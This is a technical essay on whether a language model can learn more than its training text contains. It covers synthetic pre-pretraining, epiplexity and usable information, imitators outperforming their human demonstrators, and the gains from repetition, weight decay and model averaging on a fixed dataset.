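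The models got better at finding and repeating words from much earlier in a text. Matching brackets and predicting an automaton require a similar skill. The models did not become reliably better at judging grammar, which earlier researchers had thought was why brackets help. Removing duplicates does not require a skill like finding and repeating earlier words, and a warm-up on that task lowered the 3-billion-parameter models' scores by 7.2 points on average. Jiang and colleagues had found the same task to be one of the most useful, but they used a few million tokens of it, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

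The effect of a bracket warm-up can depend on the random seed. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (August 2026), Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar tested bracket warm-ups in six European languages, with two tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and three seeds. They tested 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and bracket type on their smallest models. The warm-up helped under all three seeds in 20 combinations, hurt under all three in 6, and helped or hurt depending on the seed in the other 22. English did best, with consistent gains in 7 of its 8 combinations. One type of bracket string, with one tokenizer, helped in all six languages. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most of their configurations only once, so some of their smaller differences may be due to chance.

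In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (October 2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and got a similar gain, a 5.4% drop in perplexity. They then changed the scale of the random starting values of the model's embeddings, the parameters that represent each token. This lowered perplexity by 9.0% without any warm-up, and the advantage of the cellular automata disappeared. The warm-up had apparently been making up for a poor starting point. The result counts against pre-pretraining, but also against premise 4, because the new scale let the model learn more from the same text.

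With better starting values, the warm-up still lowered the loss when the models had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion. Stern and colleagues also asked whether a developer with a fixed amount of computation should use any of it on abstract sequences. In their experiments this never lowered the loss. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, extra passes over the text worked better. They also found that models begin to lose what they learned in the warm-up as soon as training on text begins.

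Pre-pretraining therefore probably helps when text is very scarce but computation is not. The evidence for larger datasets is mixed. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured gains on benchmarks, while Stern and colleagues found no improvement in the loss. A comparison at 3 billion parameters, with well-tuned starting values and several seeds, would help settle the question.

### Where good priors come from

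A defender of the ceiling argument could reply that a good prior is just more data, arriving by another route. Physicists learned about rotational symmetry from experiments, and machine learning researchers keep the methods that score well on real text and images. This is largely true, and the data processing inequality can allow for it. If A stands for the algorithm, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D, A) = I(X; D) + I(X; A | D)

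The last term is the information the algorithm provides about the world beyond what is in the dataset. Premise 1 sets this term to zero, which would be correct only if people had chosen the algorithm knowing nothing about the world. The strict sense of a fixed dataset does not require such ignorance, because the learner may use any algorithm.

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) estimated part of the extra term by measuring how much researchers had let their designs fit ImageNet's test images after years of comparing models on them. They imagined an expert who fell asleep when the test images first appeared, and counted the bits needed to explain to this expert how to reproduce a later model. For two well-known image networks, the count was between 362 and 1,032 bits, depending on the network and the counting method. By comparison, the labels of ImageNet's 1.2 million training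 photographs could contain up to 12 million bits. The estimate leaves out everything the expert knew before falling asleep, so the algorithm's total information is larger.

A few bits of prior information can replace a lot of data. Compared with treating every value of θ as equally likely, the mint's prior contains about 3 bits of information, and it replaces 300 tosses. Each toss is mostly noise, so a learner needs many of them to discover what the prior provides directly. The synthetic sequences may also replace a lot of data with a few bits. Jiang and colleagues note that a few lines of code can describe theirs. Lee and colleagues tried automata at four levels of complexity and found that web text benefited most from the highest level and code from an intermediate one. Choosing one of four levels adds at most 2 bits of information about the text to the algorithm.

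But a short description of a training algorithm has room only for general regularities. Recording which of a thousand villages have wells could use up a thousand bits, leaving none for how to recognise a cat. A developer could add more facts by putting an encyclopedia inside the training program, but the encyclopedia would effectively be a second dataset.

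## Information for a learner with limited computation

The number 8051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. No other pair of primes has this product, so in Shannon's sense anyone who has the number already has complete information about its factors:

H(factors | 8051) = 0

Most people who read the number still don't know its factors. A reader who has not tried any divisions might think each of the 24 primes below the number's square root equally likely to be the smaller factor. If so, the reader's surprise on learning that this factor is 83 would be ln 24, or 3.18 nats. Dividing by each prime from smallest to largest finds the factor on the 23rd attempt, and the surprise then drops to zero although the reader has received no new data.

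A better algorithm finds the factors of 8051 sooner. Pierre de Fermat's method looks for a square that exceeds the number by another square. The first square above 8051 is 8100, or 90², and the difference is 49, or 7². So 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. This takes one attempt, while dividing by each prime in turn takes 23. The method is this fast only when the two factors are close together.

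If someone tossed a coin last Tuesday and told nobody how it landed, the result is an undetermined fact, like the well in a village that the dataset never mentions. More computation will not help a learner find it. The factors of 8051, by contrast, are an uncomputed consequence, which a learner can work out with enough computation.

Ordinary facts about the world can also be uncomputed consequences of a dataset. If a dataset contains a ledger giving the height of one church tower as 35 metres and a letter describing a second tower as 20 metres taller, it implies that the second tower is 55 metres tall, even if no document states this. The ceiling argument is correct for the coin but not for the factors or the tower. Working those out adds no Shannon information, so premise 2 still holds, but premise 3 fails, as it did for the beginner who had read the rules of chess.

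A lack of computation can also look like a lack of data. Suppose a lamp has 100 switches and lights up when an odd number of the switches in some secret group are on. Slightly more than 100 records, each giving a random setting of the switches and the state of the lamp, are almost always enough to identify the group. A learner that tests every possible group has to try about 10^30 of them, while one that treats the records as equations and solves them by elimination needs roughly a million steps. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 proof by Ran Raz that a learner with too little memory needs a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of switches. Someone who watched that learner fail might conclude that it needed more data, even though the first hundred or so records contained enough information to identify the group.

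### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information to allow for limits like these. They start with a set V of prediction rules that a learner is able to use, such as all linear formulas or all neural networks of a certain size. H_V(Y | X) is the expected surprise at Y under the best rule in V that sees X, and H_V(Y) is the same for the best rule that does not see X. The usable information that X gives about Y is the difference:

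I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be much less. An intercepted message in code and the same message in plain text have equal mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But if V contains only rules for reading ordinary language, the coded message has almost no usable information about the plans. Decoding it raises the usable information from about zero to the amount in the plain text.

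Xu and colleagues misleadingly call this a violation of the data processing inequality, which is a theorem about Shannon's measure of information, not theirs. *Data Checklist* (2024) more accurately describes processing as making existing information more usable without creating any new information. If X and Y are independent, usable information is zero whatever V contains, so no choice of V helps with the unrecorded coin toss.

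Finzi and colleagues point out that this definition ignores the work of finding the best rule, which is a drawback for studying training. If the enemy always uses the same key, V might include a rule with that key built in. The messages would then count as readable, even though nobody knows which rule to use. Usable information also measures only how well a learner can predict, but two learners that predict equally well may have had to learn very different amounts.

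### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues therefore separate what a learner can learn from a dataset from what looks random to it. Imagine sending a dataset to someone in two parts. The first part is a program P that gives a probability to every possible dataset. The second part is the data, in a code based on those probabilities. A dataset with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a program that predicts well makes the second part short. A longer program may predict better, but the sender has to pay for its length. The best program is the one that minimises the expected total among all programs that finish within T steps:

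P* = argmin of |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], over programs P with running time at most T

Here X is the dataset itself, whereas in the data processing inequality it was the truth about the world. |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over the datasets that the source might produce. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, and the expected length of the second part is its time-bounded entropy:

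S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Data have high epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") when they contain many regularities that a learner can find but that no short, fast program captures. A million tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time have very little epiplexity. The program that predicts them needs only a few fixed instructions and about 10 bits to record the 80%, although encoding the tosses with that program still takes about 722,000 bits. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 a million times also has little epiplexity, but it needs almost no further bits because a short program predicts it perfectly.

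Both quantities depend on T. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a January 2026 blog post about the paper, gives the example of all the theorems that Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts. With unlimited time, a very short program can describe them by going through every possible string and keeping the ones that pass. A learner with limited time can't do this, so its best program will probably be longer and store the facts and methods that come up most often in mathematics, instead of repeating computation that would take too long. If T increases, the total length of the two parts can't rise, but the epiplexity alone can rise or fall.

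### Measuring epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs. They measure each network's length by counting the bits needed to reproduce its training. Writing out every parameter would greatly overstate the length, because a large network trained on little data contains far less information than its size suggests.

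Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first training token with the probabilities that the network gives, and both sides then train on that token. They repeat this for every token, so the two networks stay identical, and at the end the receiver has both the data and the trained network. To find the network's share of the total, the researchers subtract the number of bits that the same tokens would have taken under the final network:

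|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)]

Z_i is a training token, P_i is the network just before it trains on that token, and P_M is the network after all M tokens. This sum is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. The area is small if the loss drops at once, as with a simple pattern, or never drops, as with pure noise. It is large if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

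The Chinchilla law gives a rough figure for text. For an unlimited model, the loss above its floor after u tokens is B/u^β, and the area after D tokens comes to

S ≈ β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1 − β)

With the corrected constants and a trillion tokens, the learnable structure is about 49 billion nats, or 9 gigabytes. The text itself, encoded with the final model, would take up about 340 gigabytes, so the structure is about 2.5% of the total. The original constants, which Finzi and colleagues used, give about 11 gigabytes of structure instead of 9.

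The 9 gigabytes doesn't measure the knowledge available in a trillion tokens, because slow learning makes the area larger. If a better algorithm halved B, as in the earlier example, the estimate would fall to about 4.4 gigabytes, even though the model would finish with a lower loss. The method is therefore suited to comparing datasets under one algorithm, but it can't show whether one algorithm extracts more from a dataset than another does, as a test of premise 4 requires.

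Finzi and colleagues say that the estimate is not rigorous, for two reasons. First, it subtracts one upper limit from another, and the result may not be an upper limit on the true difference. If one code is at most 100 bits long and another at most 60, the difference can still be more than 40, because the second may be only 30 bits long. Second, the subtraction relies on a theorem about unlimited computation, which implies that a program of roughly the right length exists, but not that it runs within T steps.

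They therefore use a stricter method for their most careful measurements. A student network trains on text that a teacher network generates, and the sender needs only enough bits to cover the difference between the two networks' predictions at each step. This produces an actual code for the student, with a known running time. It takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute as the area under the loss curve, which usually gives a figure several times larger. They found that the two methods mostly ranked datasets in the same order in their tests, but warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

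Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method to compare web text, records of chess games and small greyscale pictures, with networks of up to 160 million parameters and about 5 billion tokens of each kind of data. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. The pictures had the most information in total but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was effectively random to the networks. They suggest that this helps explain why training on text improves performance on many other tasks, while training on images usually does not.

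So far, epiplexity is more useful for studying data than for training models. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) adapts the area method to models that generate their own training tasks, but only in small experiments that it describes as diagnostic. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method naturally gives a signal that takes little enough computation for a training algorithm to optimise directly on each batch of data.

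### Randomness and structure from a fixed rule

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. Suppose it turns 256 random bits into a million. The seed determines the whole string, so the string's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. But if the generator is good, no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from a million coin tosses. A test runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length.

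Finzi and colleagues prove that for any learner limited to polynomial time, the output of such a generator has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. If some fast program could predict the output better than chance, it would give the generator's strings much higher probabilities than it gives most other strings. Probabilities add up to one, so at most one string in a thousand can have more than a thousand times its equal share. Checking for unusually high probability would then be a fast test that separates the generator's output from true randomness, but a good generator passes every such test. The result assumes that good generators exist, which cryptographers believe but Finzi and colleagues do not prove.

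For a limited learner, a fixed rule can therefore turn 256 bits into a million. The extra bits don't help the learner, because they contain nothing to learn. The theoretical results on structure are weaker. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a similar assumption, that data exist whose epiplexity grows with their length, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic, and the proof gives no example. The evidence that computation can produce a lot of structure comes from experiments.

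The clearest of these experiments uses elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than the grids in the previous section. Each is a single row of cells that are either on or off, and a cell's new state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells and ran a rule for 1,000 steps from a random start, to get past the early disorder. They then trained transformers with one to nine layers to predict, from the resulting row, the row 48 steps later. They estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of these later rows.

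| Rule | How a cell changes at each step | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | It takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | It copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are off, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | Did not fall | Close to the maximum | Low |
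| 54 | It switches if at least one neighbour is on | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because it sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbor. After 48 steps, an even number, the reversals cancel out and the pattern has moved 48 places along. Under rule 30, the networks learned nothing that helped them predict the later rows, so they did no better than chance. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network that learns these patterns can predict part of the later row, and the bigger networks with more training predicted more of it.

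In Shannon's terms the three rules are equivalent, because the starting row determines the final row under each. The programs for the three rules are also almost the same length. An ordinary computer can apply any of them with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. The networks had at most nine layers and had to output the final row directly, so they couldn't easily go through the steps one by one.

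Another experiment supports this explanation. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54, and let some of them write out every fourth row before answering. With little computation, the networks that wrote out rows did worse than the ones that answered directly. Above a certain amount of computation, they suddenly did better, and their measured epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned to apply the rule itself, which takes a much shorter program than describing all the moving patterns it produces. If so, the structure that the other networks learned was a substitute for computation they could not do. A short program, perhaps the laws of physics, may also generate natural data, but running it would take far more computation than any learner will have.

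### What the result means for the ceiling argument

None of this contradicts the data processing inequality, because the later rows have no Shannon information beyond what is in the starting rows and the rule. But researchers disagree about what follows for training. Li and colleagues hold that synthetic data can be effective only when the process that makes it includes something from outside that is correlated with the truth, such as a checker or a fixed reference. This is correct for undetermined facts.

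Li and colleagues' condition requires correlation with the truth, which is too strong for consequences that the learner has not yet computed. For example, a short program can multiply random pairs of primes and list each product with its factors. The list contains no Shannon information about arithmetic, because the facts of arithmetic could not have been different, but a model with limited computation could still learn from it how to factor small numbers. The program does not meet the condition even if it counts as a fixed reference, as Li and colleagues might argue, because a truth that cannot vary is not correlated with anything. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which is about AI in physics, makes the better-supported claim that a fixed transformation can expose structure that a limited observer could not reach before. Finzi and colleagues see the same effect in AlphaZero,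 a program that learned from the rules alone to play chess far better than people.

The result also makes premise 4 harder to state. Anyone who claims that present methods extract most of the information in a dataset has to say how much it contains, and that amount depends on the learner. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) emphasises that the same market prices may be noise to one investor and contain a pattern for another with more computation or a better way of representing the data. It also points out that the epiplexity of data from a market simulator can fall sharply if the learner receives the simulator's code. A learner that knows the rule has less left to discover, just as the networks that applied rule 54 step by step no longer needed the moving patterns.

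Epiplexity counts structure of every kind, whether or not it is useful. Finzi and colleagues warn that what a model learns from high-epiplexity data may have nothing to do with its intended task. In their chess experiment, the format with more epiplexity led to better results on one of two later tasks and about equal results on the other. They also cite earlier work in which training on automata of rule 54's type helped most with later tasks. In Stern and colleagues' experiments, however, better starting values removed this kind of benefit except when text was very scarce. Noguer i Alonso similarly argues that investors can profit only from structure that improves the prediction they need by more than the model's description length.

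Epiplexity also doesn't measure truth. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the mutual information between a learner's internal state and its environment from the length of the best program for the learner's data. A large set of tables of planetary positions, calculated from Ptolemy's model with the Earth at the centre, could have high epiplexity. A network could learn a lot from them, but much of it would be about Ptolemy's circles and not about the planets. Computation also carries forward any errors in the data. If the ledger is wrong by three metres about the first church tower, the calculated height of the second will be wrong by three metres too, and further computation can reveal the mistake only if something else in the dataset conflicts with it.

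## Whether a model can do better than the people who wrote its data

According to a common version of premise 3, a model can't become more skilled than the people who wrote its data. Training rewards a language model for predicting what people wrote, so it seems the model can at best write as well as they do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, claims that copying an expert's examples can make a model as good as the expert, but no better.

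A model trained to imitate a single demonstrator who makes the same mistakes every time generally can't do better than that demonstrator. But web text has millions of authors. Their independent errors may cancel out, the model may draw on different authors for different subjects, and it may combine their knowledge to answer questions that none of them could. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls these three routes denoising, selection and generalisation.

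### Averaging out independent errors

Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge. With five such judges, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with 25, 98.3%. This illustrates a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, the first of many described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. The theorem requires each judge to be right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that percentage.

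Now suppose a model trains on the three judges' answers and imitates them perfectly. Where two judges said yes and one said no, it gives "yes" a probability of two thirds. If a program picks the model's answers at random with these probabilities, they will be right 70% of the time, no better than one judge's. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that this holds in general. If the same mix of k authors answers every question, a perfect imitator's expected score R is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best author's:

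R(imitator) = (1/k) Σ R(author i) ≤ max R(author i)

The imitator can do better if it always gives its most probable answer. Developers control how strongly it favors that answer with a setting called the temperature, τ. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose chess players in some position choose the best move 40% of the time and each of two blunders 30% of the time. An imitator at temperature 1 will do the same. At temperature 0.1 it will choose the best move 90% of the time, and at a temperature near zero it will almost always choose it. For the three judges, a temperature near zero amounts to a majority vote, so it raises the imitator's accuracy from 70% to 78.4% with no new data or further training.

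### Errors that people share

Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes. Suppose a misconception leads all the judges to the wrong answer on 20% of questions, and on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right 76.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% if all their errors were independent, and adding more judges can't raise this above 80%.

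A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows why. Let p be each judge's accuracy, ρ the correlation between two judges' being right, and X̄ the fraction of N judges who are right on a question. Then

Var(X̄) = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. About 70% of the judges are then right on every question, so the majority vote is always right. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. In the example, ρ is about 0.58 and the variance levels off at 0.1225, because nearly 88% of the judges are right on most questions and none are right on the others, however many vote.

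Human errors are often fairly independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters, and measures an average of 0.77 between those of three language models. When voters share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually agreed on the same wrong option.

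### Chess models that imitate weak players

Maia, a set of nine chess engines that learned to predict human moves, gave an early sign that imitators can beat the people they imitate. Each engine trained on games between players at one level, and each plays above that level. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compares the weakest engine to a committee of players rated 1100, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. That engine's profile on Lichess, a free chess site, has shown a rating of 1582.

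Zhang and colleagues gave the first systematic demonstration. They took about a billion games people played on Lichess in 2023 and selected those in which the players' ratings were below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. For each cap, they trained a 50-million-parameter transformer to predict the next character in a game's written record. The models never saw a board or a list of the rules. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength.

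At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated at least 450 points above an opponent should score over 90%, so the model with the cap of 1000 was far stronger than anyone it had imitated. The models beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the model with the 1000 cap, the low temperature raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of only about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move avoids many of the blunders.

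The model with the 1500 cap never exceeded that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. If so, players rated 1500 mostly make the same mistakes as each other. In support, they found that players' moves in the same position varied less in the datasets with higher caps. They could measure this only in positions that many games reach, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

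The models also can't have simply counted votes, because after about the fifteenth move almost every position in the dataset occurs only once. A model has to work out which positions are similar enough to pool their votes. How well it does this depends on its prior and its training, and a better algorithm could improve both.

### Right answers among mostly wrong ones

When a question has many possible answers, a model's top answer can be right even if most of its data is wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than each of the wrong ones. Abreu and colleagues tested this with facts about fictional people and places, which the model could not have learned earlier. They simulated 100 authors who each had a random 20% of the facts right and made random errors in the rest, so on a typical fact about 20 authors agreed on the right answer and the other 80 were wrong in different ways.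 After training on the authors' paragraphs, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, got over 80% of the facts right at temperature zero. At temperature 1 it did about as well as a single author.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested far heavier noise on pictures of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled picture, they added 100 with labels chosen at random from the ten digits. About 10 of those random labels were right by chance, so about 11 labels in 101 were correct, while each wrong digit appeared about 10 times. A network trained on these labels still recognised 91% of the digits in a clean test set.

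Among 101 such labels for a single picture, the correct digit would lead each wrong digit by an average of only 11 to 10. Chance would usually hide that lead, and the most common label would be right less than a fifth of the time. The network does much better because it pools labels across thousands of pictures of the same digit. Its accuracy was essentially the same whether the random labels were on the correctly labelled pictures or on different ones.

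The correct label must remain the most common one. In a version of the experiment with 20 noisy labels for each correct one, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one. The network also needs more correct labels as the noise increases. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. A fixed dataset can therefore be too noisy for its size, even if the correct label is slightly more common than any other.

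*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching result for unlimited data. If there are K possible labels and errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the threshold is 90%, and about 89% of the labels were wrong in Rolnick and colleagues' hardest test.

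### Errors that follow a rule

Many human errors are not random, because people learn the same wrong rule from each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%. A model with 86 million parameters assigned it 59.0% when the errors were random, but 48.8% (49.3% among solutions of equal length) when all the errors on a type of problem followed one false rule. On 500 test problems, the models trained on random errors answered 52.8% correctly, compared with 35.5% for those trained on consistent errors.

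Larger models, up to 3 billion parameters, were no better at rejecting the false rule. When Krestnikov made false solutions outnumber correct ones 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem, which left the correct solution slightly ahead, at 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. An earlier version of the paper argued that models prefer truth because it compresses better, but Krestnikov withdrew the evidence after further experiments failed to support it.

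The number of errors in a dataset therefore matters less than whether a model can learn to predict them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a similar result for linear models that learn from unreliable sources. A source's value depends on the errors that remain after the model has fitted the source's answers, so its raw error rate can be a poor guide.

### Combining what different authors know

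Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the same mix of authors answers every question, but people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On an equal mixture of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the doctor writes 90% of the medical text, a model that imitates their text perfectly will be right 84% of the time in both fields (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), even at temperature 1. If the two wrote equally often about both fields, the model would score 60%.

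Abreu and colleagues prove that an imitator of two authors, a and b, can beat both in this way only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an author's expected score on a question, g is the author's share of the text about it, and E is the average over questions. On the whole, authors who know more about a question have to write more about it. In their experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the fictional facts into 5,000 topics and gave each author only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough authors, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as the authors kept more closely to the facts they knew.

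This route fails on subjects where the least informed people write the most. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives conspiracy theories as a likely case, and notes that a model imitating text about astrology will answer like an astrologer.

### Questions that no author could answer

Averaging and selection only work if someone who contributed to the dataset knows the answer, so Zhang and colleagues warn that their chess result is not evidence that a model can find new solutions that human experts could not. To test whether a model can go further, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that combined two facts from different authors. For example, one author might know who composed a song and another might know where that composer was born, but neither knows both facts. The dataset therefore implies where the song's composer was born, although nobody wrote it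 down.

They trained a billion-parameter model on paragraphs of single facts, along with 80,000 combined facts that one author did know. It learned nearly all the single facts, but it answered only 34% of the questions that no author could have answered. Guessing from which words go together would have got 20% right. Rewording the single facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact before answering raised it to over 60%.

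A learner that made full use of this dataset would have scored close to 100%. Ordinary training left most of these consequences unused, and the largest gain came from using more computation per answer without adding new facts. This is evidence against premise 4, although only from a small model and an artificial dataset.

Text also records events that its writers did not understand. Someone who notes where Venus appears each night need not know anything about its orbit, but a model has to capture the pattern to predict the notes well. Cunningham suggests that such a model might answer a direct question about Venus with the astronomers' mistaken theory, but complete a sentence from an observer's log with the true position. This case was hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear example in 2023.

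### Where the limit on imitation lies

A model can outperform the people who wrote its data without violating the data processing inequality, which limits the model to the information in the whole dataset. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, an answer from a judge with 70% accuracy carries 0.082 nats of information about the truth. Answers from three such judges, working independently, together carry 0.212 nats, and a model that trains on all three can use all of it. Those who claim that an imitator can't surpass the people it imitates mistake one judge's 0.082 nats for the limit.

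Premise 3 is still correct about errors that every author shares. If nothing else in the dataset conflicts with such an error, a model trained to imitate the authors will repeat it, unless its algorithm has a prior that happens to favour the truth. Without such a prior, correcting the error requires information from outside the text, such as the results of games that a chess program plays against itself.

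## Repeating, regularising and averaging on the same text

Premise 4 is that present methods already extract most of the information in a dataset. Researchers can test this by keeping the text fixed and increasing computation. If the premise were true, changing the algorithm would barely lower the held-out loss. Several teams ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026, and the loss fell considerably, though their datasets were thousands of times smaller than those used to train leading models.

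Nearly all of these experiments keep the dataset strictly fixed. The researchers use some held-out text to choose their settings, but picking the best of a thousand settings adds at most 10 bits of information.

### How many passes help

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known result on repetition, published by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023. For up to about four epochs, repeating text is nearly as good as training on new text, and each further epoch helps less. A developer with a trillion tokens would then have the equivalent of almost four trillion. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, that would cut the reducible loss of a model of unlimited size from 0.085 to about 0.051 nats.

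In Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 formula, epochs after the fourth eventually become useless but never do harm. Kim and colleagues disagree, because their own models overfitted after too many epochs. They note that Muennighoff's team also saw overfitting, but left out most of the affected runs when fitting the formula.

Xu and colleagues point out that the 2023 experiments also kept weight decay at the usual value of 0.1. With weight decay tuned, the models in Kim and colleagues' main experiments did best with 8 or 16 epochs, depending on their size. Xu and colleagues' smallest models did best with as many as 64. The four-epoch rule therefore describes one training recipe, not how much a model can learn from a text.

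### Much stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues ran most of their experiments on 200 million tokens of web text. Their standard recipe used a weight decay of 0.1, and they tuned the learning rate, number of epochs and model size. The recipe's best loss was 3.75. A model with ten times as many parameters improved on a small one by less than 0.1 nats.

They then also tuned weight decay separately for each model size. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. The two largest models therefore needed about 30 times the usual value of 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 3.2 shrinks every parameter by 0.32% at each step, compared with 0.01% at the usual value. Raising weight decay strengthens the algorithm's prior in favour of small parameters.

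With this change, larger models were always better, and a simple formula described the improvement (N is the number of parameters in billions):

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The 3.43 is the loss the recipe would approach as model size increased without limit. According to the formula, the model with 1.4 billion parameters has a loss only about 0.035 nats above that limit, so the extrapolation is short. The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach that limit, and 2.09 times as much to match the best model Kim and colleagues trained.

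Developers could easily have missed this. With strong weight decay, the loss falls more slowly for most of the run and drops below that of the usual recipe only near the end, so anyone who compared the two early would choose the wrong one. The settings also have to change with model size. When Kim and colleagues trained their larger models with the weight decay that worked best for the smallest, bigger models were no longer reliably better.

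Xu and colleagues, a separate team, got a similar result with 100 million tokens. The loss of a 664-million-parameter model fell from 3.82 with the usual weight decay to 3.37 when they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together.

### Averaging separately trained models

An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained models. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.92 and 2.30 nats, or 1.61 on average. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.25, which has a loss of only 1.39 nats. The loss is lower because the models disagree, so averaging two identical models would gain nothing. Kim and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaled the result, which also never gives a higher loss than the members' average.

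Their models all learned from the same 200 million tokens and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text. Either difference alone gave most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li to explain why averaging helps. Data often contain several clues to the same answer, and a single model tends to learn only one of them. Models with different random starts learn different clues, so their average uses more of the clues in the data. The models have to learn independently for this to work. When Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, as parts of one larger model, the result was only 0.02 nats better than a single model.

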